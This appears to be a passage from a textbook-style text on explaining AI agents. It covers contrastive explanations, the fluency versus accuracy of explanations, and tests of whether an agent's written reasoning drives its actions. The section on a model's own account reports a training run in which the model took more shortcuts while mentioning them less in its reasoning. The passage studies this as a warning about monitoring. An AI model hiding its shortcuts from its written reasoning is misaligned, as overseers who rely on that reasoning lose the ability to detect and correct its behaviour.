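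Answering a narrower question can also shorten an explanation. A contrastive explanation covers only why an agent took one action rather than another, so it can leave out conditions that apply equally to both. Winikoff generated 1,000 random agents of realistic size and compared full and contrastive explanations of their actions. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same however long the full one became.

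Reading an explanation also takes time. The explanations that Sukkerd and colleagues tested raised the chance of a correct judgement by 21 to 31 percentage points. If a wrong judgement wastes ten minutes, such an explanation saves two or three minutes on average, so it is worth half a minute of reading. If the operator can no longer change anything, or has to react within two seconds, the same explanation belongs in the log.

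Winikoff's results are a reason for a system not to explain everything without being asked. He also mentions a study in which people who received explanations were less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations told them what they already knew. It seems sensible for the system to interrupt with an explanation when it departs from what the operator expects and the operator can still respond, and otherwise to wait for a question. None of these studies measured how an interruption affects someone who is busy with another task, so an engineer would have to test this rule in the operator's actual work.

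### Fluent text

Language models can turn charts and scores into readable answers, as TalkToAgent does for the water tanks, but the text sounds equally confident whether or not it is true. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents in Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. They trained three agents with different priorities: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model then answered questions about the agents' decisions in 41 scenarios.

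To score an answer, the researchers had a second language model derive five predictions from it, each stating what the agent would do after a certain change to the situation. They then made each change, ran the agent, and counted the prediction as correct only if the agent behaved as predicted. Language models also rated the fluency of each answer.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
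|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with the output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model, simplest version | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with a structured choice of tools | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a step to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with a test of each claim on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model's explanations were almost four times as fluent as the dashboard's but no more accurate. Asking the model to reconsider its draft did not help either. The last row shows the researchers' own method, FAX, which splits a draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. If the draft attributes an action to the presence of iron, for example, FAX removes the iron and checks whether the action changes. It keeps the claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those it cannot settle.

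Even with FAX, more than half of the predictions were wrong. A true statement can lead to a wrong prediction, and each answer faces its own set of tests, so the score isn't the share of true statements in an answer. FAX also had an advantage because the evaluation edited the situation, as FAX does when it checks claims. But the comparison with reflection supports the main point that the improvement came from running the agent and that the language model could not get it by rereading its own text.

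Kim, Mun and colleagues also found that familiar tasks can make an explanation look better than it is. On well-known datasets, a language model can often guess the system's output from general knowledge alone. A tester should therefore measure how well people or programs predict the system's output without the explanation, and credit the explanation only with the improvement.

### A system's own account

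Some agents are language models that write out their reasoning before they act. This text is convenient for explaining the agent, but it is another output of the system, and training can change it separately from the behaviour it describes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the safety measures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. While preparing the model, Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for the model's behaviour, had accidentally been applied to its written reasoning. To estimate the effect, the company analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts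 in the solutions increased by 26%. Someone who relied on the reasoning would therefore have thought that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts about as often as before.

This was one small run with an unusual mistake, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often other agents leave things out. But the run does show that an agent's own account needs checking like any other explanation.

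One way to check whether an agent's written reasoning explains its decision is to alter the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this with agents that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. It compares their decisions after complete reasoning, truncated reasoning, and neutral filler. If the decision is the same in all three cases, it probably did not depend on the written reasons. The filler condition tests whether the content matters or only the presence of some text.

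*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies a stricter standard to robots that describe a scene in words before they move. Under this standard, the reasoning is faithful only if changing a step changes the action accordingly. Suppose a robot writes that a cup is on the left and then reaches left. An engineer can change "left" to "right" in the text without changing the camera image. If the arm still reaches left, the original text was not the reason for the movement, even though it described the scene correctly.

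An explanation can be useful without passing this test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that seeing a language model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. That may be enough for an operator who only needs to know what the agent will do next, but an engineer who wants to change the agent's behaviour needs to know what causes it.

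To find a reason that the agent never wrote down, the engineer has to change the situation the agent faced, because editing the text or cutting it short won't reveal that reason. If the delivery robot writes that it took a detour because the corridor was crowded, the engineer can empty the corridor in a simulator and see whether the robot still takes the detour. If it does, the engineer can vary the battery level, the urgency and the other inputs until the route changes.
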